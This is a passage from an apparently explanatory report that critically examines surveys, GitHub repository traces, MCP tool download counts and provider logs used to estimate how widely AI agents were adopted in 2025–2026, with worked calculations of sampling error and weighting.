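"At least experimenting" covers a great deal. If the shop's owner tries an agent for an afternoon and forgets about it, she can truthfully say yes. McKinsey also asked about scaling, meaning that an organisation is extending its use of agents beyond a trial. In the next year's survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, reported how the answers had changed:

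| Annual revenue | Scaling agents, 2025 | Scaling agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller | 22% | 22% |

The 2025 share for all organisations must therefore lie between 22% and 27%. Subtracting it from 62% leaves 35% to 40%, so more than half of the organisations in the 62% were only experimenting.

The increase at large organisations is probably more than chance. Even if only 500 respondents a year came from them, random sampling would rarely produce a change of more than about six points, and the share rose by 13. The gap between large and smaller organisations is harder to interpret. An organisation counts if it is scaling agents in one or more functions, such as sales or finance, and large organisations have more functions. If each function independently has a 5% chance of scaling agents, an organisation with two functions has about a 10% chance of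 counting and one with ten has about a 40% chance. The number of functions wouldn't explain why the large organisations' share rose so much in a year, unless use within each function was rising too.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys leaders of US organisations with at least a billion dollars in revenue. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports that 53% of 204 respondents' organisations had deployed agents. The total combines three answers: scaling agents across several functions (29%), orchestrating several agents across workflows (18%), and "developing/implementing" multi-agent systems (6%). An organisation could give the last answer before any such system was running. The total excludes another 35% that were piloting agents; including pilots, as McKinsey did in its 62% figure, would have raised it to 88%.

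KPMG's 53% and McKinsey's 40% for large organisations are closer than they look, because KPMG covers one country, interviews senior leaders and counts some development work. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), a separate survey covering 20 countries, reports that 32% of companies were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were orchestrating several.

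### A quarterly series that fell and rose again

KPMG's US survey is also one of the few that ask about agents every quarter. The results look strange in sequence:

| Quarter | Organisations deploying agents |
|---|---|
| First of 2025 | 11% |
| Third of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 26% |
| First of 2026 | 55% |
| Second of 2026 | 53% |
| Third of 2026 | 62%, including those "developing" agents |

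It is hard to believe that more than a third of the organisations with agents removed them in the autumn of 2025 and that twice as many had them by the spring. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) also questioned the fall, saying that the 26% did not match what the firm saw among leading companies and suggesting that leaders had adopted more sophisticated definitions of a true agent. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that respondents were using their own definitions, in which case looser ones could partly explain the earlier rise from 11% to 42%. KPMG did not question that rise, which *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) presented as evidence that AI had "crossed a critical threshold".

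The group of respondents probably changed as well. In the same survey as the fall to 26%, the share of leaders who said their board members had substantial AI expertise was 40%, up from 8% two quarters earlier, which is a faster rise than boards could plausibly have achieved by learning. KPMG says it surveyed 130 people, but its data tables add up to 305 answers per question, so the margin of error is also uncertain. With 130 randomly chosen respondents, it would be about eight percentage points either way.

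Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, reports that 62% of large companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter, although the article's headline says "now deploying". This was a rise of nine points, but if KPMG again surveyed about 200 people, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly ten points between two quarters. The longer trend is more convincing. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) put deployment at 12% in 2024, and sampling error could not plausibly explain a rise from 12% to more than 50%.

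### Developers and executives who plan to use agents

Surveys of individuals can be just as ambiguous. Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2026), summarising the OECD's paper on agentic AI, reports that nearly half of the respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used agents or planned to. That figure combines programmers who use a coding agent all day with those who intend to try one next year. The respondents were also people who visit a programming site and answer its survey, so the result is weak evidence about office workers, or even about programmers in general.

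The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) gives a much higher figure, with 82% of executives planning to adopt agents within one to three years. This figure counts plans, not adoption, and some of the plans run to late 2028. The Forum wrote the report with Capgemini, which sells technology services.

Executives' plans are a poor guide to what their organisations will do. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about half that share reported an actual reduction a year later. Plans to adopt agents may not fail at the same rate, but it would be unwise to treat the 82% as a forecast.

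### Official statistics set an upper limit

Government statisticians usually ask firms about AI in general. Since agents are a kind of AI, the share of firms using them can't be higher than the share using AI, provided that everyone understands the terms in the same way. OECD business statistics therefore give a rough upper limit on the use of agents. In 2025, 20% of all firms and over 52% of large firms used AI, according to *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

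McKinsey's 62% for agents is three times the official figure for all AI, so it can't describe firms in general. The 2026 edition confirms that the sample is unusual, since nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. The results for the largest organisations are more consistent with official statistics. In 2025, 27% of them were scaling agents, well below the official 52% of large firms using AI, although official statistics usually count firms as large from 250 employees, a much lower threshold than McKinsey's billion dollars in revenue.

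An OECD survey also shows how the sample can affect adoption figures. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, surveyed small and medium-sized businesses in 12 countries and found some of them experimenting with agents. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% of the 2,018 respondents used at least one application with AI in it, whereas OECD statistics for 2025 gave 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The survey reached respondents through online platforms, where businesses that already use a lot of technology are easier to find, and Bianchini and colleagues say their sample is not representative. The survey's wording may also account for part of the gap, because much ordinary software now includes some AI.

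*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used AI. That is more than three times the OECD's figure. Those countries may well be ahead of the average, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Part of the gap could come from what counts as "use". The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over three years. A statistician's questionnaire that asks about specific technologies might miss such light use.

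The best samples so far are in the OECD's 2026 surveys of over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, which the organisation describes as representative across 13 countries. The first edition, in 2022, covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The OECD's December 2026 brief, *The employment impact of AI*, uses the new data to report that few firms say AI played a major role in cutting staff, but its results concern AI as a whole. Adding a question about agents to surveys of this quality would be more useful than many more polls of executives, especially if the question described what the software does and avoided the word "agent".

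The main surveys compare as follows:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,993 respondents | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Respondents from organisations above $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 204 US leaders, same size of organisation | Scaling, orchestrating or developing agents | 53% |
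| Stack Overflow | Users of a programming site | Using agents or planning to | Nearly half |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Executives | Planning to adopt agents within three years | 82% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Firm actively uses any AI | 69% |
| OECD business statistics, 2025 | Firms | Firm uses any AI | 20% |

### Which firms, and how much each one counts

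Even with a perfect sample, an estimate of AI use depends on how much weight each firm is given. Suppose a country has 950 small firms, 40 medium-sized and 10 large, and that 17%, 30% and 52% of them, respectively, use AI. About 18% of all its firms then use AI, but a survey that samples the same number of firms of each size, and does not correct for this, will report 33%. If small, medium-sized and large firms have 20, 120 and 2,000 employees each, 34% of employees work for a firm that uses AI.

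The first and third results are both correct but measure different things. A company selling software subscriptions to firms needs the first, while a government worried about jobs needs something closer to the third. The second is an error that readers can't detect unless the pollster explains how it weighted the results. The 34% figure also doesn't mean that 34% of employees use AI, because a firm with 2,000 staff counts in full even if only three of them use it.

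Respondents may not know the answer. The head of a company with 50,000 employees is unlikely to know about every agent that its engineers have installed, and may count a chatbot as an agent because its vendor calls it one. Vendors' loose use of the word therefore affects the survey results, which vendors then use in their advertising.

Many of the organisations that pay for these surveys sell advice or services connected with agents. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is more likely to affect which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline. Some do publish unwelcome results, including KPMG's 26% and, in McKinsey's latest summary, the unchanged 37% of respondents who see any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit.

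### 306 people who build agents

Another approach is to ask people who already work on agents what those agents do. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. They found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, 70% relied on prompting an existing model without further training, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge their work.

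The study can't be used to estimate how common agents are, because everyone in it works with them. It does help explain what a "yes" in the other surveys might mean. An agent that stops after ten steps could still pass the 2025 Index's test of three tool calls, but it is far from the unattended digital worker that some executives picture. The practitioners' answers date from 2025, and developers may give newer models more freedom.

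### A 19-point fall in one month

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, October 2026) reported on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked whether an organisation lets agents make certain changes to its live software after automated tests but no human review, or is working towards this within a year. The combined share was 75% in July and 56% in August.

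The 56% described in the headline as enterprises "trusting" agents to make such changes include 24% that were only preparing to allow them. The other 32% already did, but only for low-risk agents or changes. These percentages exclude the 16% of the 140 respondents to August's survey that had no autonomous agents, so they are shares of about 118 organisations.

How large a fall could sampling produce if no organisation had changed its policy? For two random samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ from a population in which a share $p$ would say yes, 95% of differences are smaller than

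$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

With $p$ at 0.655, midway between the two results, and 118 organisations in each month, this comes to 12 points. If July had only 60 organisations, it comes to about 15. With 118 in each month, a fall of 19 points would occur by chance in roughly one pair of samples in 500, so random sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

But these were not random samples, because a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part each month. If 90% of software companies and 40% of banks would say yes in every month, a sample with 70% software companies and 30% banks would give 75%, while one with 32% software companies and 68% banks would give 56%. The whole fall could therefore come from a change in who answered, and a larger sample would not help if the same kinds of people volunteered.

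Plumb notes that people with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. This should have raised the August figure slightly rather than lowered it, because these buyers were the more permissive group in July, at 88%. Their own figure fell to 61% in August. Plumb takes this as a sign of a meaningful shift, but acknowledges that it may not extend to other companies.

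Another result in the article also suggests that the sample changed. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt such tools that quickly, so the August group probably contained more of OpenAI's customers. Some organisations may still have become more cautious, but VentureBeat would have to survey the same organisations twice to find out.

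### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. According to Blake, the main reasons are unclear value and failures of governance. The deadline is still a year away, and the surveys can't show whether the forecast is on course, because they count organisations, not projects. A company that starts ten projects and cancels five has exceeded Gartner's predicted rate but still appears in every survey as a user of agents, so rising adoption is not evidence against the forecast.

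Falling adoption would not have been good evidence for Gartner's prediction either. When KPMG's figure dropped from 42% to 26%, the number of organisations deploying agents had apparently shrunk by 38%, close to Gartner's 40%. But anyone who said in January 2026 that the prediction had come true early would have had to withdraw the claim a quarter later. A proper test requires a list of projects that existed on a given date and a rule for when a project counts as cancelled. Companies often let failed pilots lapse without announcing it, and many would have cancelled ordinary software projects at a high rate too.

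Another Gartner forecast falls due this month. In August 2025, the company predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Adoption surveys can't test this forecast either, because they count organisations rather than applications. Software makers have added many features that they call agents, and by their labels the share may well have reached 40%. It could be much lower under the stricter standard Gartner used when it complained about agent washing.

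## Estimating use from code repositories and tool downloads, 2025–2026

Coding agents leave public evidence of their work, so researchers can study their use without surveys. Most of this evidence is on GitHub, where programmers save each set of changes to a project as a commit and propose larger changes to its maintainers through a pull request.

### What a coding agent leaves behind

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list the traces of dozens of coding agents. If the online shop's code were public, the agent that fixed the discount bug could have left any of these:

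- An agent file. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. Programmers often store these files with the code so that colleagues' agents can use them.
- An entry in `.gitignore`, a project's list of files to keep out of the shared code. If the list names CLAUDE.md, somebody probably has that file and has chosen not to publish it.
- A co-author line. By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a line that names Claude as co-author.
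- A marked pull request. Codex does not sign its commits, but it normally gives its branch, the separate copy of the code it works on, a name that starts with "codex/".

On 20 October 2025, simple searches of GitHub returned about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's email address and 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch names. These totals are a poor measure of how many projects use agents, because one busy project can account for thousands of matches.

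Users of an agent called Aider often keep its instructions in a file named CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for rules meant for people, so Robbes and colleagues don't treat the file as a sign of Aider use. They are less strict about what counts as an agent. Their definition, like Willison's, requires an agent to use tools in a loop, yet their list includes ChatGPT. A programmer who pastes in code from an ordinary chat and credits ChatGPT as co-author would probably count as a user of a coding agent.

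### The same projects, searched three times

Calculating a rate of adoption from traces requires a fixed list of projects. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used a list of about 130,000, drawn up on 29 August 2025. Each project had at least ten stars, 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and some activity in the previous three months. The list excluded forks, which are copies of other projects. GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of projects, so the list covers less than 0.1% of them.

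*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in January 2026, and its revised version uses data from 21 February. The researchers searched again in early April and compared the result with a second list, of projects created after the first list was made.

| Date of search | Projects searched | Low estimate | High estimate |
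|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | First list, about 130,000 | 15% | 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | First list, 128,018 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Early April 2026 | First list, 127,670 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Early April 2026 | New projects, 12,794 | 71.8% | 76.1% |

The first three rows cover nearly the same projects, so a change of sample cannot explain the rise, though it might in KPMG's or VentureBeat's surveys. But the measure is largely cumulative, so the rate could hardly have fallen. A project with one agent commit since January 2025 stays in the total even if its developers never used an agent again. The researchers also tracked more agents, 48 in the autumn and 54 in February, which would have raised the count a little even if behaviour had not changed.

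The date of each project's first trace is better evidence of growth. In the February data, Robbes and colleagues found that adoption sped up when Claude Code came out in late February 2025, and again in mid-May as Codex and others arrived. It slowed in the autumn, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. All of these data came from a single search with one set of rules, so changes to the rules cannot have caused these shifts.

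### How 7,680 projects become 72% or 76%

The 12,794 new projects divide like this:

| Trace found | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent file in the project | 6,169 | 48.2% |
| Agent file named only in `.gitignore` | 1,511 | 11.8% |
| No file trace, but an agent's commit or pull request | 1,510 | 11.8% |
| No trace | 3,604 | 28.2% |

The first two rows add up to 7,680 projects with file traces. Adding the 1,510 that had only commit traces gives 9,190, or 71.8%, which is the low estimate.

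Some of the remaining 3,604 projects probably use agents without any visible sign. To guess how many, Robbes and colleagues went back to the 7,680 projects with file traces and found that 5,624 of them, or 73.2%, also had commit traces. A search of commits and pull requests therefore misses about a quarter of the projects already known from their files. If it misses the same share of agent users that have no file traces, the 1,510 it found are only 73.2% of the real number:

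$$\frac{1{,}510}{0.7323} \approx 2{,}062$$

Adding 2,062 to 7,680 gives 9,742 projects, or 76.1%.

This estimate assumes that agent users are equally likely to leave a commit trace whether or not they leave a file trace. Ecologists make the same assumption when they estimate a lake's fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The assumption may well be wrong here, because a developer who keeps agent files private may also switch off the co-author line. The search would then find fewer than 73.2% of such users, and if it found half of them, the total would be 83.6%. But some projects with agent files may have given up on agents after a brief trial. The search would then find more than 73.2% of real users, and if it found 90%, the total would be 73.1%.

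So the result for new projects does not depend much on the assumption, because file traces alone account for 60% of them. It matters more for the older projects, only 14.7% of which had file traces in April. For them, the same correction raises the estimate by about a quarter, from 26.5% to 32.9%.

### Fast-growing projects and projects about agents

A more serious problem with the 72% is that projects using agents may have been more likely to make the list. New projects had at most seven months to reach ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and agents make the commits and lines of code much easier to produce. If half of all new projects use agents, and 20% of those reach the thresholds but only 8% of the others do, 71% of the new projects on the list will use agents.

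Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their figures are consistent with it. Among the new projects, 49% of the tenth with the fewest commits had file traces, compared with 69% of the tenth with the most. The rate was highest among the very youngest projects, at about 72%, and was 44% among the oldest, which were around six months old. Newer projects may be more likely to use agents, but the youngest also had to reach 100 commits within weeks, which is much harder than doing so in half a year.

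The ten-star requirement favours projects on fashionable subjects, which in early 2026 included agents. The topic labels on new projects that used agents were overwhelmingly about AI, including "mcp", "ai-agents", "openclaw" and "claude-code". People who build software for agents are unusually likely to use agents to build it. Most projects have no topic labels, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole result. If 30% of the new projects were about agents and 95% of those used them, adoption among the rest would still be 62%.

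The gap between old and new projects also appears within single companies. Of Microsoft's 52 new projects on the list, 63% had file traces, compared with 31% of its 934 older ones. The new list includes some extreme cases, such as one developer who had 110 new projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft. Counting projects gives that person 110 times the weight that counting developers would.

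The 72% figure is evidence that agent use was normal by April 2026 in new, active public projects that had attracted some attention. The figure is probably too high for new projects in general, and it is now eight months old.

### Hidden agents and unused files

An agent's work can go undetected if a programmer uses a setting to turn off Claude Code's co-author line, changes the prefix of Codex's branches, or commits the agent's code by hand. Robbes and colleagues tested whether projects that stopped showing agent commits had stopped using agents. Of the 500 projects with the steepest falls to zero, half had added or edited an agent instruction file afterwards. Few people would maintain instructions for a tool they had abandoned, so many of these projects were probably still using agents that no longer showed up in the commits.

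Robbes and colleagues also suspect that hidden agent use is more common in new projects. The median commit that appeared to be written by a person added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, an increase they call implausible unless agents wrote many of the commits in the new projects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a project in its first months consists mostly of new code, whoever writes it, while people working on a ten-year-old program make many small repairs. A fair test would compare the new projects with older ones when they were the same age, before agents existed.

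The opposite error is to count a project whose agent file nobody uses. Of the new projects with a visible agent file, 23% had no detectable agent commits, while in 41% agents contributed to more than a fifth of the commits. All of these projects count equally towards the 72%. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active projects on 16 October 2026, states that it measures whether an agent file exists, not whether anyone uses an agent.

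Projects that use coding agents may use them very little. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 projects over three months. The average was nearly 11 per project, but the median was only one or two, depending on project size, because a small group of heavy users produced most of the activity.

### Why the ranking of agents depends on the search

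Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million code repositories, with no minimum number of stars. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for commits authored by Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In nearly all the others, a person was listed as the author and Claude appeared only in the commit message.

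Khosravani and Mockus found just 843 commits by Codex in the same data, though GitHub had about 2.1 million matches for its branch names that month. In their comparison with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents, Codex had the most pull requests and Claude Code the most commits. A study of pull requests alone would have missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits. They describe *Agentic Much?*, an earlier study by Robbes and colleagues, as limited to pull requests, but it also covers files and commits, which is a good reason to prefer its totals.

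The huge collection also gives a much lower adoption rate than the 15–19% that Robbes and colleagues reported in October 2025. That month, the seven agents in the collection's table had signed commits in at most 128,133 of 180 million projects, or about 0.07%. Both rates can be right, because most public repositories are small, old or abandoned, and developers are unlikely to run agents on them. Neither rate covers private company code, where employers pay for the subscriptions and use may be higher.

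Khosravani and Mockus's count of Claude Code commits is less reliable as a measure of growth. It reached 886,122 by April 2026, barely more than in October, although Robbes and colleagues found a sharp rise at the start of the year. A change in how Khosravani and Mockus searched the April data may explain the difference.

Other trackers count activity instead of projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 17.4% of the 7,998 most recent public pull requests showed a sign of agent use, and Claude Code accounted for 13.2%. Older bots that update a project's software libraries produced another 13.8%. Random error in a sample of that size is less than one percentage point, but these were consecutive pull requests from one moment, and a few busy accounts could have affected the result.

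The site also reports that Claude Code's pull requests rose 21% in a week, to 455,000. Its companion page, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, warns that large counts based on an agent's own signature can swing by 30 to 40% between runs. The 21% rise could therefore be noise.

### What 177,436 agent tools are for

GitHub traces cover only software development. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines tools published for agents of any kind, based on servers for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. Studying these tools can show what agents are able to do, but not how independently they work.

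Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, an online registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to screen their descriptions and remove those that were only documentation or unrelated code. The remaining 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, offered 177,436 tools.

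The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read information, as the shop's `search_orders` does. Reasoning tools, such as a calculator or a planner, work on information. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button on a web page. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their choices matched the model's 81% of the time.

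To find out what work the tools support, Stein matched them to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. Its 18,796 tasks are too many to fit in a prompt, so the model first picked one of 12 broad areas, then one of about 33 groups within it, then one of about 47 tasks, considering roughly 92 options per tool. Human reviewers agreed with the model's broad area 78% of the time, but their agreement with one another was only fair (a kappa of 0.32). The narrower matches were less reliable still, and Stein mostly uses the broad ones.

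Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, followed by business management, finance and customer service at 18%. O\*NET also surveys workers on how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, and by that measure most action tools support jobs of medium consequence. Because the measure rates occupations rather than tools, a program that sharpens medical images is rated as high-stakes for the profession it supports, even though it cannot prescribe a drug.

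Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than its high stakes would predict. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold rise was close to the 36-fold rise in the total number of tools over the same period, so payments were probably not growing faster than the rest.

### Why a download is not a call

Published tools may go unused, so Stein weighted them by downloads. Download counts were available for 3,854 of the servers from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Their monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Servers used mainly for software and IT received 90% of the downloads. Over the 16 months of data, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of tools that control a browser or a whole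 computer.

A download count records how many times computers fetched a copy of a server. If a programmer installs a database server once and her agent queries it 5,000 times, the count rises by one. If an automated test system installs the same server on a clean machine 200 times a day, the count rises by 200 a day, even if no agent ever calls it. Servers that run on the internet need no download, and neither do the built-in connectors in chat products such as Claude, so the counts overrepresent use by programmers. On Smithery, which records use more directly, IT tools made up about 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

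The 65% is even further from measuring a share of agents' activity. The libraries count downloads of servers, each of which may hold many tools, and Stein treats one download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose one server has two tools for reading documents, and another, for controlling a browser, has eight action tools and two perception tools. If the first has 900 downloads and the second 100, action tools make up 29% of "use". If the figures change to 600 and 400, the share becomes 62%. The browser server's share of downloads rises from 10% to 40%, and each of those downloads counts as eight uses of action tools.

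The direction of the trend is still believable. Stein used the same list of tools for each server throughout, so the rise must come from changes in which servers people downloaded, not from servers adding tools. Among servers published by registered companies, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. By early 2026, developers were clearly giving agents more ways to change things. Measuring how often agents used them would require logs kept by the companies that run the models.

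Location is uncertain for similar reasons. About half of the PyPI downloads came from internet addresses in the United States, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 57%. An address shows the machine's location, which may differ from the developer's. For example, a developer in Nairobi may well rent a machine in Virginia.

### Tools that agents helped to write

Stein also searched the servers' own code for signs of coding agents, using much the same traces as Robbes and colleagues and counting only those from a project's first 30 days. The share of new servers with these signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of an agent.

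This is not far below the 72% for new GitHub projects, and the two samples have different weaknesses. Stein required only one star and set no minimum amount of code, so fast-growing projects had less of an advantage, but the sample includes only projects about agents.

Stein counted any mention of a coding agent's name in a commit message or pull request as a sign of agent use. This sign is also a poor fit for these projects because people build MCP servers to work with products like Claude Code. A programmer who writes "fix connection to Claude Code" may have typed every line by hand. In a check of 197 projects, 55 had some sign of an agent. The most common was a mention, found in 37 of the 55, and as many as 28 of the 55 may have had neither an agent file nor a co-author line.

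The same check suggested that the search also misses many projects. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, judged that AI had written much of the introductory page in 85 of the 197 projects, but only 24 of those were among the 55. The other 61 may not have used a coding agent, since a programmer can ask an ordinary chatbot to write an introduction and paste it in.

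## What providers' and employers' logs show, 2025–2026

The companies that run the models can see which tools an agent called, how long it worked and when a person stopped it, far more than can be learned from a co-author line on GitHub or a tool download. Employers can also see who had access to an agent but never opened it. Since late 2025, several of these companies have published studies of their own records. They counted different things (people, sessions, tool calls or tokens), which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

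### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. This is broader than Willison's definition because it requires neither a loop nor a goal. It suits log analysis because logs record tool calls but not goals.

The researchers drew on Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The API data covers thousands of customers and could include, for example, an agent that books restaurants. But each request arrives separately, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same run, so the researchers could study only single tool calls, not how long an agent worked. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly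 for software.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In the Claude Code data, a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have trusted the product more or given it harder tasks.

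The figure then slipped from mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users was doubling. New users alone could cause such a fall, even if nobody changed how they worked. Suppose 0.2% of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes and none of the newcomers' do. If both groups take equal numbers of turns, 0.1% of all turns last that long, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If the newcomers' share rises to three-quarters, only 0.05% of all turns last that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes.

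Turn length is also only a rough guide to how much an agent did, because four sub-agents working at once can finish an hour's work in 15 minutes, and a faster model shortens every turn. It is not comparable to a time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the run and step in when it goes wrong instead of checking every step. This makes sense, because someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt.

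Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from differences between users. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, instead measured independence by who made the decisions. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The discount bug fits this pattern, since the programmer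 chose the goal and the agent chose the commands and the edit.

The study also found that people increasingly used Claude Code, a coding agent, for work other than coding. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to about 20%. It would therefore be a mistake to count Claude Code users as programmers.

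People whom the model rated as experts in their task got more from the agent. Their prompts set off 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. Sessions met a strict standard of success 28–33% of the time for people of intermediate skill or better, and 15% of the time for novices. The comparison controls for the type and value of the task, but the skill rating and the judgement of success came from the same transcript. Correcting Claude makes a user look like an expert and may also make the session succeed, so the method itself could produce some of the link between skill and success.

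### Half of the calls, perhaps a tenth of the sessions

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder reported this under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, but a field's share of tool calls does not measure whether agents exist there.

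Suppose an API handles one coding session of 200 calls and 100 booking sessions of two calls each. Coding and booking then have 200 calls each, so a random sample of calls will make coding look like half of all agent use. It is one session in 101, or about 1%. In general, if coding makes up a share $q$ of the calls, and sessions average $c_1$ calls for coding and $c_2$ for everything else, coding's share of sessions is

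$$s = \frac{q/c_1}{q/c_1 + (1-q)/c_2}$$

If $q$ is one half and coding sessions are ten times as long as the others, $s$ is about 9%. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many sequential calls, but it cannot apply this correction because $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unknown without linked requests.

A sample of calls works well for estimating how many actions agents take or how much computing they need, but it is less suited to judging how often a session includes a serious action. Only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If an agent searches for a restaurant table and then makes a booking that can't be cancelled, half of its calls are irreversible and every session contains one. If each of 200 calls in a coding session had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 80% of such sessions would contain at least one. The true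 share of sessions with an irreversible call could be far from either result, and it can't be calculated from the 0.8% alone.

Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspect that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests.

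### A browser agent used for almost everything else

Perplexity used a stricter definition for its Comet browser and got very different results. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied millions of Comet users from July to October 2025. It counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as email, so searching the web did not count.

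Productivity tasks made up 36% of Comet's agentic queries, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. More than half of the queries were for personal use. The agent worked most often in Google Docs, email and LinkedIn. GitHub accounted for less than 2% of queries, even though people who work in digital technology were the largest group of users, at 28%. They presumably had better tools for writing code and used Comet for other things.

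These shares exclude business customers, so work is probably a larger part of browser-agent use than the reported 30%. Yang and colleagues also count anyone who makes even one agentic query as an adopter, so the number of adopters is sensitive to errors. Comet starts the agent based on a query's wording. If it wrongly started the agent for one ordinary query in a hundred, a person who made 30 ordinary queries would have a 26% chance of being counted as an adopter.

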